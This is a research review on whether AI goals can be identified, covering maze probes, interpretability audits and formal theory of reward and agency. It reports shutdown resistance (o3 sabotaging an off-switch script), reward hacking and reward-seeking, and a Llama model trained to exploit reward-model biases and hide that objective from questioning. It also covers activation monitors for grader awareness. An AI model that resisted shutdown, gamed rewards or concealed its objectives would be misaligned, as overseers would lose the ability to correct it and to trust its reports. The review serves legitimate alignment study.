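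Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, examined a model's internals while it pursued a known goal. They had gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, move through mazes to a goal square, with the whole maze written out in the prompt. They then trained probes, small classifiers that take the model's activations as input, to classify the square at given coordinates as open, a wall, the agent's location or the goal.

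In mazes of 11 by 11 squares, a nonlinear probe was right about 76 percent of the time and a linear one only 39 percent, so the model doesn't seem to store its map linearly. The decoded map usually showed the goal in several neighboring squares, but the best estimate of the goal's position was on average less than two steps off, even in the largest mazes.

On these decoded maps, 82.5 percent of the model's moves were optimal. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, an average of 58 percent were right on the decoded map, so the model may sometimes have failed because of a poor map rather than a weak goal. But in an open area two of the four moves usually lead toward the goal, so a wrong move can easily be right on a slightly different map. Consistent with this, the share of wrong moves that were right on the decoded map was 88 percent in fairly open mazes and 37 percent in the densest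 ones. Also, more of the model's moves were optimal in the real maze, about 87 percent, than on the decoded map.

Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once from its activations. After the model had reasoned about the maze, the probe got the next move right 66 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Before the reasoning, it got the next move right only 42 percent of the time but was better at longer sequences, with the first five moves all right in 7 percent of cases (guessing would give 0.1 percent). Reasoning seems to make the activations encode less about the overall route and more about the next step.

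A probe can find information in the activations that the model doesn't use. To test whether the model used it, Arghal and colleagues replaced some activations with those from a maze where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing them in a single layer, at the positions the probes had read, didn't change the model's moves. To change the moves, they had to replace the activations in all layers at once, either at the text of the maze or immediately before the model's answer.

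Even a map that the model certainly uses wouldn't reveal its goal, because a model with the goal of avoiding the goal square would need the same map as one with the goal of reaching it. The best evidence that the model was drawn to something the prompt didn't mention came from its behavior. When the researchers put a useless key in the maze, the model picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and three quarters of its suboptimal moves were toward the key. They suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

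### One thousand networks and two tasks

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) tested whether a goal learned in training can be identified from a network's weights. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two classification tasks with artificial data. They then trained linear and nonlinear classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. These classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that their choice of classifier could explain this result, but they argue that the problem is more fundamental because so many different sets of weights can serve the same goal that most pairs of goals become indistinguishable.

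The experiment shows only that these classifiers couldn't extract a network's task from a list of numbers. The weights contain at least as much information as the behavior, because anyone who has them can run the network on examples from both tasks. If it sorts only the first task's examples correctly, it evidently learned the first task. If it sorts both equally well, the two "goals" lead to the same behavior on those examples, and the usual ambiguity about which one it learned remains.

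The experiment is also weak evidence about large models. A linear classifier does not model its surroundings or make plans, and its goal is just the task it was trained on. The experiment required a method that works across a thousand separately trained networks, while the auditors of a language model have one network and can run it on as many inputs as they like.

Two of Rajcic and Søgaard's conceptual arguments are harder to dismiss. The first is that a mouse may reliably search for cheese while representing only something yellow. Its surroundings then help determine what its goal is, and even a perfect reading of its brain would not show that the goal is cheese. They also cite a study of mice whose neurons tracked progress through a task and didn't need to represent any particular goal. Searching a network for a stored goal could fail for the same reason, even if the network behaves as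 if it had one.

### A planted objective

Researchers can make the search more realistic by planting an objective in a large model and asking others to find it. In 2025, Anthropic ran such an auditing game with four teams. The model had learned to exploit the biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and to hide this. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar model, built from Llama 3.3 70B and released for others to study.

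The researchers first trained Llama on documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as favoring film recommendations and needless decimal places. They then trained it to prefer answers that exploited all but five of these biases. They observed the finished model exploiting those five as well, and this behavior suggests that it had acquired something more general than a collection of habits. Finally, they trained the model to resist questions about its objective.

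After this last step, automated questioning almost never produced a confession, even when the questioner already knew the secret. Two indirect methods also failed, one in which the model writes the user's side of a conversation and one in which it completes a third-person description of "the assistant." With Anthropic's original model, these methods had revealed something about the biases in 1.2 and 11.4 percent of samples, respectively.

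Sheshadri and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into thousands of features. Among the 20 features most active on their training prompts, they found one that responded when the model exploited a bias, whether by recommending a film or adding a decimal place. The same feature responded to the documents that described the biases. The model seems to have connected these behaviors with each other and with the information about reward models in those documents.

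However, the researchers knew what they were looking for. In the original Llama, this feature responds mostly to chemistry and other technical text, so auditors who came across it might not have realized it was important. Sheshadri and colleagues did not run a new game with their model, and they say they do not know whether the feature would have helped a team find the objective.

### Predicting what an edit will do

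A planted objective may be unusually easy to see in a model's activations. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested tools of this kind on behavior that nobody had planted. Their automated system, CHIVE, looks for odd behavior in a model's answers, then edits the prompt to find the cause. For example, Google's Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 answers. When CHIVE changed the function's misleading parameter names from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30.

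The researchers turned such experiments into 1,294 claims that a particular edit would change a particular behavior of Gemma. A claim counted as true if the edit changed the behavior's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points. Claude Opus 4.8 read each transcript and estimated the probability that the claim was true, with or without a tool for reading Gemma's activations. The score is the chance that Claude rated a random true claim above a random false one, so guessing would give 0.5.

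| What Opus 4.8 could use | Score |
|---|---|
| The transcript alone | 0.814 |
| The transcript and a model trained to answer questions about activations | 0.810 |
| The transcript and a model that describes activations in words | 0.808 |
| The transcript and a sparse autoencoder | 0.812 |

None of the tools improved the predictions. The result was the same with a second target model and with GPT-5.5 making the predictions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did considerably worse with two of the tools than without them. The tools influenced the predictions, but they misled the predicting model about as often as they helped it. In one case, Gemma had to look up a streaming channel that the user hadn't named, and chose "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated function. The description of Gemma's activations mentioned famous streamers, one of whom is called xqc, which led Opus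 to the wrong answer.

The tools usually detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but hardly ever a connection between them. Among 479 true claims, Karvonen and colleagues found only three for which the verbal descriptions included the causal link. They think this explains why the same tools had clearly helped in auditing games, where a planted objective shows up as a concept unrelated to the conversation, such as reward models in a recipe. The cause of natural behavior is usually already in the prompt, where anyone can read it.

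The test had limits. Opus could read activations but not change them, because changing them would have come close to running the experiment. Most of the behaviors were also simple mistakes or odd choices, and more elaborate behavior, such as fooling a grader, might leave clearer traces.

Activations may also contain useful information that these tools miss. In *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), researchers trained the model Qwen3.6-27B to answer questions about its own conduct in a separate role, called the observer. Test questions included whether it had lied under pressure or changed its opinion to suit the user. On the same scale as above, the observer scored 0.907 on average, compared with 0.828 for a more capable model that read only the transcripts. Two larger models given the same training scored 0.684 and 0.647, which suggests that the observer benefited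 from sharing a network with the model it described. But these two also scored far below the transcript reader, which had no such training, so something besides not sharing that network may have lowered their scores. Karvonen and colleagues had found no such benefit in a similar comparison, where two smaller models learned to predict each other's behavior as well as their own.

These studies score an answer by checking it against what the model did or would do, so even a perfect observer would tell us only about the model's policy. That could be very useful for catching lies, but it wouldn't distinguish between two goals that lead to the same policy.

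### Awareness of being graded

Developers already use activations to look for thoughts that a model doesn't write down. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) reports that the company sampled episodes from the model's reinforcement learning and checked the activations for signs that the model was thinking about how its work would be graded. It found such signs in about 5 percent of the episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading.

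If the monitor is accurate, reading a model's written reasoning isn't enough to know what it is considering. But the monitor is hard to check, because nobody has a list of episodes in which the model was really thinking about its grader. If only a few percent of readings are positive, even a low rate of false alarms could account for many of them.

Being aware of a grader is also not the same as having the goal of pleasing it. A model that only wants to write correct code may still consider how someone will check the code, just as an honest student knows that an exam will be marked. To find out whether this thought affects the model's behavior, one has to change the thought and see whether the behavior changes, as in the experiments on the grader gap.

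Karvonen and colleagues discuss this problem in a blog post about Anthropic's reports. A typical finding is that a model which got around a restriction regarded doing so as legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model would have respected the restriction when it considered getting around it illegitimate, and the activations don't show whether it would have. They recommend treating causal claims from interpretability tools as suggestive evidence. They also recommend stating what a reader could have learned from the transcript alone, since most of the case studies don't make this comparison.

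### Persuading people who can't read activations

Suppose a better interpretability tool indicated that a model was planning something terrible, although everything it had done looked harmless. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that this would probably not persuade a company to withdraw the model, because few people could judge the method for themselves and withdrawing a model is expensive. To convince enough people, the evidence would have to include behavior they could recognize as bad. One reader took this as a challenge to interpretability researchers to explain their evidence better.

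Redwood Research agrees that internal evidence can be useful in other ways. The AI company's staff might trust it enough to take precautions, and it could support one interpretation of an act of sabotage over another. Above all, it could guide investigators' search, for example by leading them to an input on which the model does something plainly harmful. They would have to show that they hadn't searched too hard, because enough searching might make any model look bad.

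The randomNum case is a small example of how this can work. The description of Gemma's activations included a random number "between min and max", which suggested that the parameter names caused the error, and renaming them confirmed it. But investigators can often find the cause without such a hint. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which a tool had revealed the cause of a strange behavior, and described only the behavior to two older Claude models. In every case, both models named the cause within their first three guesses in at least 60 percent of attempts. The tools may be more valuable before anyone has noticed anything strange, when investigators have to decide which of a million transcripts to read.

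## What formal definitions of goals and agency have predicted, 2018 to 2026

It isn't obvious that the 2017 theorem did any predictive work, which would require a claim that could have been false and that informal thinking had not already reached. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves find Theorem 1 unsurprising, because it assumes nothing about the planner. In the language of probability it comes down to one line:

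P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) · P(p), summed over planners p

The left side, the probability of a policy given a reward function, is undefined until someone assigns a probability to each planner, and observing the policy can't determine those probabilities. Hume had already made the philosophical point, and economists had always had to assume some planner.

The failure of simplicity can more plausibly be called a prediction, because Armstrong at first thought simplicity might solve the problem. Settling the question required choosing a measure of description length and working out how long the degenerate decompositions are under it. The proof covers only the near-ties in length, and the rest is still a conjecture.

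The experiment by Shah and colleagues is also relevant because the network that predicted behavior best inferred almost worthless rewards. Neural networks have a bias toward simple solutions, but it didn't help. Although the result comes from a single type of network, it is what the theorem would have led one to expect, and one probably wouldn't have expected it otherwise.

The theorem may not have helped anyone detect goals in AI models. Højmark and colleagues begin their introduction with the agent that ran right instead of seeking the coin. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) traces the worry about reward-seeking models to long essays by Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, whose arguments are mostly in prose. Creating a situation in which two possible goals lead to different actions is an old idea in experimental design, and a researcher could easily have had it without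 knowing the theorem.

The theory of partial identifiability deserves more credit, because it shows what additional evidence would help. For example, a judge who makes mistakes can reveal more about a goal than one who never does, and an observer can learn the rewards of an agent whose choices are partly random by watching it act at two different levels of patience. Probably no one would have reached either conclusion without the equations.

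### Proxies and the limits of rewards

Joar Skalse and three coauthors published another negative result, on reward hacking, in 2022. They compared a true reward function with a proxy that a developer uses in its place. The proxy is hackable if some change of policy raises expected proxy reward but lowers expected true reward.

A proxy might seem safe if it only leaves out part of what matters or ignores small distinctions. For example, a person might gain 1 point from each weekday exercise session and 3 from each weekend session. One coach counts all sessions equally, and another counts only weekend sessions.

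| Week | True reward | All sessions | Weekend sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five weekday sessions | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Two weekend sessions | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| One weekend session | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The person loses one point by switching from two weekend sessions to five weekday sessions, which pleases the first coach, and two points by switching from five weekday sessions to one weekend session, which pleases the second.

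Skalse and his coauthors proved that an agent free to choose any policy, including random ones, can always find such an exchange unless the two reward functions rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. Expected reward is the sum of how often the agent does each thing, weighted by the reward for doing it, so two sums with really different weights move in opposite directions under some exchange. Safe proxies do exist when the agent has only a few policies to choose from. For example, if the person can only exercise never, at weekends or every day, neither count reverses the true order of those three options.

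This result contradicted a reasonable intuition, so it counts as predictive work. It is less useful to a developer than it looks, because the definition covers every possible exchange, even very unlikely ones. The first coach's count is highest when the person exercises every day, and that is also the best week, so fully maximizing this proxy would do no harm even though it is hackable.

Much of the recent discussion uses "reward hacking" to describe an agent's behavior. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, defines it as taking actions that earn high reward but that the designers didn't intend. Reward-seeking means reasoning about what would earn high reward and acting accordingly. A model that could hard-code the answers to a test, but refrains because a grader would probably notice, is seeking reward without hacking it. The well-known agent that drove a boat in circles to collect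 points hacked its reward without seeking it, because it had no concept of a reward model. Researchers who confuse the two will misread their experiments, but distinguishing them required no mathematics.

Formal work also tested the reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton put forward in 2004. It holds that we can understand all goals as maximizing accumulated reward. Abel and Ho review later work on the hypothesis. One way to test it is to divide policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones, then look for a reward function under which every acceptable policy accumulates more reward than every unacceptable one.

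Suppose a person wants to do the same activity on weekdays as at weekends and doesn't care which. Write T and E for the weekday rewards of television and exercise, and T′ and E′ for the weekend ones. Then

T + T′ > T + E′, so T′ > E′

E + E′ > E + T′, so E′ > T′

No reward function satisfies both lines. Abel and colleagues proved in 2021 that if rewards may depend only on the most recent state, every finite environment has some set of acceptable policies that no reward function can express. In 2023 Bowling and colleagues found the exact conditions under which such rewards can represent a preference. The preference must satisfy the four standard axioms of expected utility and a fifth about time, under which, roughly, putting the same step in front of two futures shrinks the difference between them by a fixed factor. The hypothesis could have been true without restriction, and researchers needed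 a formal definition to find where it fails.

### Most goals favor staying switched on

If researchers can't identify an agent's goal, they can still ask what most goals would lead it to do. Alexander Turner and colleagues did this in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), which contains the best-known positive prediction from formal definitions of agency.

Suppose an agent can let someone switch it off, which leads to one permanent outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. Four different rewards can be assigned to these outcomes in 24 ways, and the off state gets the highest reward in 6. In the other 18, a patient optimal agent stays on. Turner and colleagues define the power of a position as, roughly, the best result an agent could get from it, averaged over many possible goals. If the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, the off state is worth 0.5 on average, while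 the best of the other three outcomes is worth 0.75. Turner and colleagues' theorems extend this counting to any environment in which one option leads to all the outcomes another does, up to relabeling, plus others.

The prediction depends on which goals one counts. In 2018 Rohin Shah criticized a popular argument that sufficiently rational AI must pursue goals because any agent with consistent preferences maximizes some utility function. He objected that if the utility function may depend on the whole history of the world, every behavior maximizes one, such as the function that gives 1 to whatever the agent actually does and 0 to anything else. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy decomposition in another setting. Turner pointed out that his result also no longer holds if goals can reward any sequence of actions for its own sake, because as many of those goals favor shutdown as oppose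 it.

Real agents also get their goals through training, which doesn't choose them at random. In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár therefore considered only goals that fit the training rewards. Training provides no evidence about the rewards of states the agent has never visited. If a new situation offers a choice between shutdown and several unfamiliar states, one can swap the rewards of those states without contradicting the training record, so the earlier counting argument still applies. They conclude that a trained agent would probably avoid shutdown. Their proof assumes an idealized agent that learns one of the compatible goals without bias toward any of them and then pursues it optimally. They didn't test the result on trained networks. The first assumption matters because some compatible goals were evidently much easier for the coin agent's network to learn than others.

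Turner later became the most prominent critic of the 2021 paper. He wrote that he sometimes fantasized about retracting it, because readers applied its theorems about optimal policies to trained systems that are far from optimal. He continued to defend his 2022 paper with Prasad Tadepalli, which replaces optimality with the weaker condition that changing an agent's parameters can redirect it toward many different outcomes. But he also worried about how people would use that result.

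Some models have since resisted shutdown. Palisade Research reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged a script that would have switched it off before it finished its tasks. This fits the theorems, but it fits equally well with the simpler idea that training rewarded o3 for finishing tasks. Steve Omohundro had already made the central claim in 2008, arguing without theorems that most goals give an AI reasons to protect itself and acquire resources. The formal work made the conditions for this claim much clearer and exposed an assumption about goals that informal versions had left unstated.

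### Capable agents and their models of the world

Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it does nearly as well as possible under a wide range of changes to that environment. Their result counts against the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that intelligent behavior doesn't require an internal model because a robot can use the world itself as its model. In 2025, Richens and Everitt worked with David Abel and Alexis Bellot to extend the result to agents that can achieve many different goals in a single environment.

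The 2025 proof shows how to extract the model from the agent's choices. Suppose pressing a button turns on a light 70 percent of the time, and an observer doesn't know this number. The observer asks the agent to press the button ten times and lets it choose beforehand whether success means the light comes on more than *k* times or at most *k* times.

| k | Chance of more than k | Chance of at most k | A competent agent's choice |
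|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 65% | 35% | More than 6 |
| 7 | 38% | 62% | At most 7 |

The agent's choice changes between 6 and 7, so it must expect about 7 successes in 10. Asking about more presses gives a finer estimate. This method resembles Amin and Singh's gambles, in which the point of indifference revealed how much an agent valued a state.

The guaranteed accuracy improves as the agent fails less often and can handle longer goals. An agent that only has to get the next step right doesn't need such a model. Richens and colleagues tested the procedure on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. They recovered the transitions with little error on average, even though the agents violated the theorem's assumptions by failing completely at some goals.

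This is a strong case for formal definitions. Informed people disagreed about the claim, and the condition that the agent must handle goals of more than one step would be hard to guess. However, "contain" means only that someone could calculate the model from the policy, so an enormous table of good actions for every goal would qualify. Bellot and colleagues use their world models to represent an AI's decision-making, without claiming anything about how the AI works inside.

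The theorem also makes the assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann avoided. The observer sets the goal and assumes that the agent pursues it competently. Under those conditions, the observer can infer the agent's beliefs from its behavior quite well.

### How far to push a proxy

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure when people start to aim at it. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Jacek Karwowski and colleagues worked out when this happens to a proxy that an agent maximizes.

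Suppose a student has four hours to divide between practice and exam tricks. An hour of practice adds 3 points of understanding and 1 point to the exam score, while an hour of tricks adds 1 point of understanding and 3 points to the score. A tutor cares about understanding but trains the student on the score. The training increases the time spent on each activity in proportion to its effect on the score, so the student adds three hours of tricks for each hour of practice until no time is left. After that, the student can raise the score only by replacing practice with tricks.

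| Practice | Tricks | Exam score | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | 0 hours | 0 | 0 |
| 1 hour | 3 hours | 10 | 6 |
| 0 hours | 4 hours | 12 | 4 |

Understanding rises with the score until the time runs out, and then falls. Karwowski and colleagues show that this is the general pattern. Until training reaches a limit, training on any proxy less than 90 degrees from the true reward increases both rewards. At the limit, training has to change direction, which may lower the true reward.

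They derive a stopping rule from the geometry. The developer adds an upper bound on the angle between the proxy and the true reward to the angle between the proxy and the direction in which training is moving. As long as the sum is at most 90 degrees, the true reward can't fall. In the example, the two rewards are 53 degrees apart, and after the time runs out, training moves at 63 degrees to the exam score, which is the proxy. The sum is 116 degrees, so the tutor should stop, and applying the rule doesn't require knowing that understanding was the true goal.

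In simulations of small environments, Karwowski and colleagues found a decline in about a fifth of cases. This usefully corrects both the informal law and the theorem on hackable proxies, since almost every proxy is hackable but most of those they tried caused no decline. Their stopping rule prevents the decline, but it often stops too early and gives up reward the agent could have earned safely. It also requires the bound on the angle, which a developer of a large language model doesn't have.

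The best-known measurements for language models drew little on such theory. In 2022, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained models against an imperfect reward model and scored them with a better one. As training continued, the scores from the better model rose and then fell along smooth curves, which the researchers described with formulas fitted to the data.

Other researchers did make predictions first. When developers train a language model on human ratings, they usually penalize it for moving too far from its original behavior, as measured by the KL divergence. Thomas Kwa and colleagues proved in 2024 that this penalty can fail if the proxy reward, which is learned from those ratings, has heavy-tailed errors, meaning that enormous errors aren't rare enough. The model can then earn a very high proxy reward through a few extreme outputs while staying close to its original behavior and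 becoming no more useful. They checked several open reward models and found errors consistent with light tails, so the condition for this failure didn't seem to hold.

In the same year, Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a definition of reward hacking that fixes a weakness of the 2022 one. It assumes that proxy and true reward are correlated under a reference policy, and it says hacking occurs when maximizing the proxy leaves the agent with less true reward than the reference policy had. From this they derived that developers should penalize the agent for differing from the reference policy in the situations it ends up in, rather than in its probabilities for individual actions. This recommendation could be tested, and experiments with simulated traffic, insulin dosing and language model training mostly favored their penalty.

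### Distances between goals

Developers who learn a reward function from data want to know how far it is from the right one. Comparing reward values directly is misleading, because potential shaping can change them greatly without affecting any decision. In 2020 Adam Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance called EPIC, which removes differences due to shaping and units before comparing the functions. In 2023 Skalse and colleagues proposed a family of distances called STARC.

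One way to remove the shaping is to choose a reference policy and replace each reward by

r + γ · V(next state) − V(state)

where V is the expected total from following that policy. In the earlier door example, with γ at 0.9, let the reference policy be to go from A to B at once. V is then 1 in A under both reward functions. In B it is 0 under the original reward and 10 under the shaped one.

| | Original reward | Shaped reward |
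|---|---|---|
| Stay in A for one step | 0 + 0.9 · 1 − 1 = −0.1 | 0 + 0.9 · 1 − 1 = −0.1 |
| Go from A to B | 1 + 0.9 · 0 − 1 = 0 | −8 + 0.9 · 10 − 1 = 0 |
| Spend one step in B | 0 + 0.9 · 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 + 0.9 · 10 − 10 = 0 |

Both columns now show only what an agent loses by waiting, and they match, so the distance is zero. STARC also rescales each column to a standard size before comparing them, so doubling every reward doesn't change the distance.

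If the door leads back into A, then for staying, the same calculation gives −1 under the original reward and 8 under the shaped one. After rescaling, the two rewards are opposites, so the distance between them is as large as it can be. A distance of zero in one environment therefore doesn't guarantee a small distance in another.

Gleave and colleagues found in simulated tasks that the EPIC distance predicts how well an agent will do after training on a learned reward function, including in a maze that differed from the one that supplied the data. Skalse and colleagues proved that STARC distances give both upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret, so a small distance guarantees small regret and a large distance guarantees that some policy choice would go badly. EPIC has no such guarantee. Any other distance with both properties must agree with STARC up to constant factors.

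These distances made further predictions possible. Skalse and Abate proved that even the slightest error about an agent's patience can produce a large error in the inferred reward, a result that requires a way to measure the error in the reward. Nobody seems to have suspected this result beforehand, and its main use so far has been in other proofs.

### Measuring whether a system has a goal at all

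Definitions of goal-directedness are supposed to distinguish agents from other systems. Langosco and colleagues used the comparison between agents and devices, introduced by Laurent Orseau and colleagues in 2018, to quantify something they had already seen in their simulated agent's behavior.

Zachary Kenton and colleagues proposed in 2022 that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. One can test this by changing the effects of a system's actions and checking whether its policy changes. A person who learns that a bridge is closed takes another route, but a river doesn't change course to benefit someone downstream. The result can depend on what one counts as part of the system. The trained coin agent keeps running to the right after the coin moves, but the agent together with its training program would adapt.

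Psychologists have used a similar test on animals for decades. As Abel and Ho describe it, experimenters move the water in a maze and watch whether a rat stops going to the old place. If it soon stops, they conclude that it had a goal. Otherwise, they attribute the behavior to habit. Kenton and colleagues add a precise procedure for drawing a causal diagram from such tests and state the conditions under which it is correct. They use it mainly to settle how researchers should draw such diagrams.

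Matt MacDermott and colleagues turned goal-directedness into a quantity in 2024. They ask how much better one can predict a system's choices by supposing that it pursues a given goal with some amount of noise than by guessing at random. A mouse that turns toward cheese at 80 percent of forks with two branches scores

1 + 0.8 · log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 · log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.28 bits per choice

A mouse that always turns toward it scores 1 bit, and one that turns at random scores zero. In small experiments, the score fell when the researchers made an agent's choices more random. The definition more or less guarantees this, so the experiments mainly show that the calculation works.

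Rajcic and Søgaard criticize this measure using unusual cases. If there is no cheese in the maze, no behavior can score above zero, so a wandering mouse is rated as goal-directed toward cheese as any other mouse. If every path leads into a black hole, a mouse that collects black holes scores the same as one that moves at random. MacDermott and colleagues had already proved that a system can't be goal-directed toward something it can't affect, which covers some of these cases.

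The objection about detail is more serious, because a tennis player who wants to win and one who wants to win within two hours may play the same match. Someone has to decide which goals to compare before calculating anything. With a second mouse, the calculation also soon becomes too large to carry out, because each mouse's best move depends on its guess about the other's.

Tom Everitt and colleagues (2025) used a different measure to test how fully language models use their abilities. They estimated a model's abilities on subtasks, calculated how well it should do on the whole task if it used them fully, and compared that with its actual performance. Most models fell short, by an amount that was fairly consistent across tasks and that encouraging prompts changed only moderately. These results are informative about language models because they could have turned out differently, and measuring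 them required a definition that separates willingness from ability. But Everitt and colleagues found the consistency by measurement rather than deriving it from the definition.

### What training will favor

The newest formal work tries to predict which traits a model will acquire. It relies on the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Suppose 10 percent of a model's attempts at a task involve reasoning about the grader. These succeed 60 percent of the time and the others 50 percent. If training makes each kind of attempt more common in proportion to its success, the share after one step is

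0.1 · 0.6 / (0.1 · 0.6 + 0.9 · 0.5) = 0.06 / 0.51 ≈ 11.8 percent

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* tested the equation on sycophancy. A language model with 0.5 billion parameters answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a user's suggestion, and training rewarded only correct answers. The suggestions were right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 percent of the time, depending on the run. The researchers measured how often the model changed its answer to match when they changed a wrong suggestion. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong one, and the equation closely tracked the change throughout.

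However, the researchers needed the model's probabilities after each training step to apply the equation, so they were accounting for changes that had already happened. The direction of the result is also unsurprising, because with four options, a suggestion that is right half the time beats guessing, and a model that is poor at arithmetic does better by accepting it.

The prediction most relevant to identifying goals comes from a framework that Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published on December 3, 2026. It implies that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work on every kind of task, such as reward-seeking. This is because every kind of task can strengthen a habit of asking what the grader wants, while a trick that works on only one kind is strengthened only by that kind.

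An earlier essay, *Physics of RL*, analyzes a toy version in which each attempt at a task either involves reward-seeking or relies on local skills. Both approaches improve with practice, and practice in one environment partly carries over to similar ones. With a single environment, reward-seeking takes over only if it starts with an advantage that local skills are slow to remove or improves much faster than they do. Adding environments usually helps reward-seeking. In the simulations, multiplying the number of environments by a roughly constant factor could offset each tenfold drop in the initial frequency of reward-seeking.

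The essay's author considers several of the assumptions unrealistic, including that local skills and reward-seeking skills don't affect each other. The result also depends on reward-seeking having an advantage on average and carrying over at least as well as local skills do. One reader thought the model formalized an existing intuition but added the new idea that a motive might spread because it improves faster at earning reward. The reader also found it quite plausible that narrower motives learn faster.

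Van der Weij and colleagues report that their framework held up in several training pipelines and models. This supports the equation, but testing what it implies about variety requires comparing runs that use the same amount of compute and differ in how many kinds of task they include. The evidence on whether ordinary training produces reward-seeking is mixed. Højmark and colleagues found that it grew during one training run of o3, but vigji applied their method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. Less varied training might explain the difference, as might scale or how well the models absorbed the documents.

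### How the results compare

Impossibility proofs are the most secure of these results, partly because they need no checking beyond the proof itself. Predictions about what agents will do depend on trained systems resembling the idealized ones, and researchers have mostly tested these predictions in small simulations. Several of those tests still supported a claim that nobody had reached by informal argument.

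| Result | How researchers checked it | Whether it did predictive work |
|---|---|---|
| Every goal fits every policy | Proof | Hardly, since the point was already familiar |
| Simplicity doesn't single out the goal | Proof of the near-ties, and one learning experiment | Yes, though part of it is still a conjecture |
| Almost every proxy is hackable | Proof | Yes, but it doesn't show which proxies do harm |
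| Some goals have no reward function | Proof | Yes |
| Most goals favor avoiding shutdown | Proof for idealized agents | It clarified an older informal prediction |
| Capable general agents contain world models | Proof and small simulations | Yes |
| When a proxy starts to do harm | Small simulations | Yes, if the developer can bound the proxy's error |
| EPIC and STARC distances | Proof and simulated tasks | Yes, mainly as a basis for other results |
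| Measures of goal-directedness | Small examples and tests of language models | Little, since they mostly describe |
| Varied training favors reward-seeking | Toy simulations | Too early to judge |
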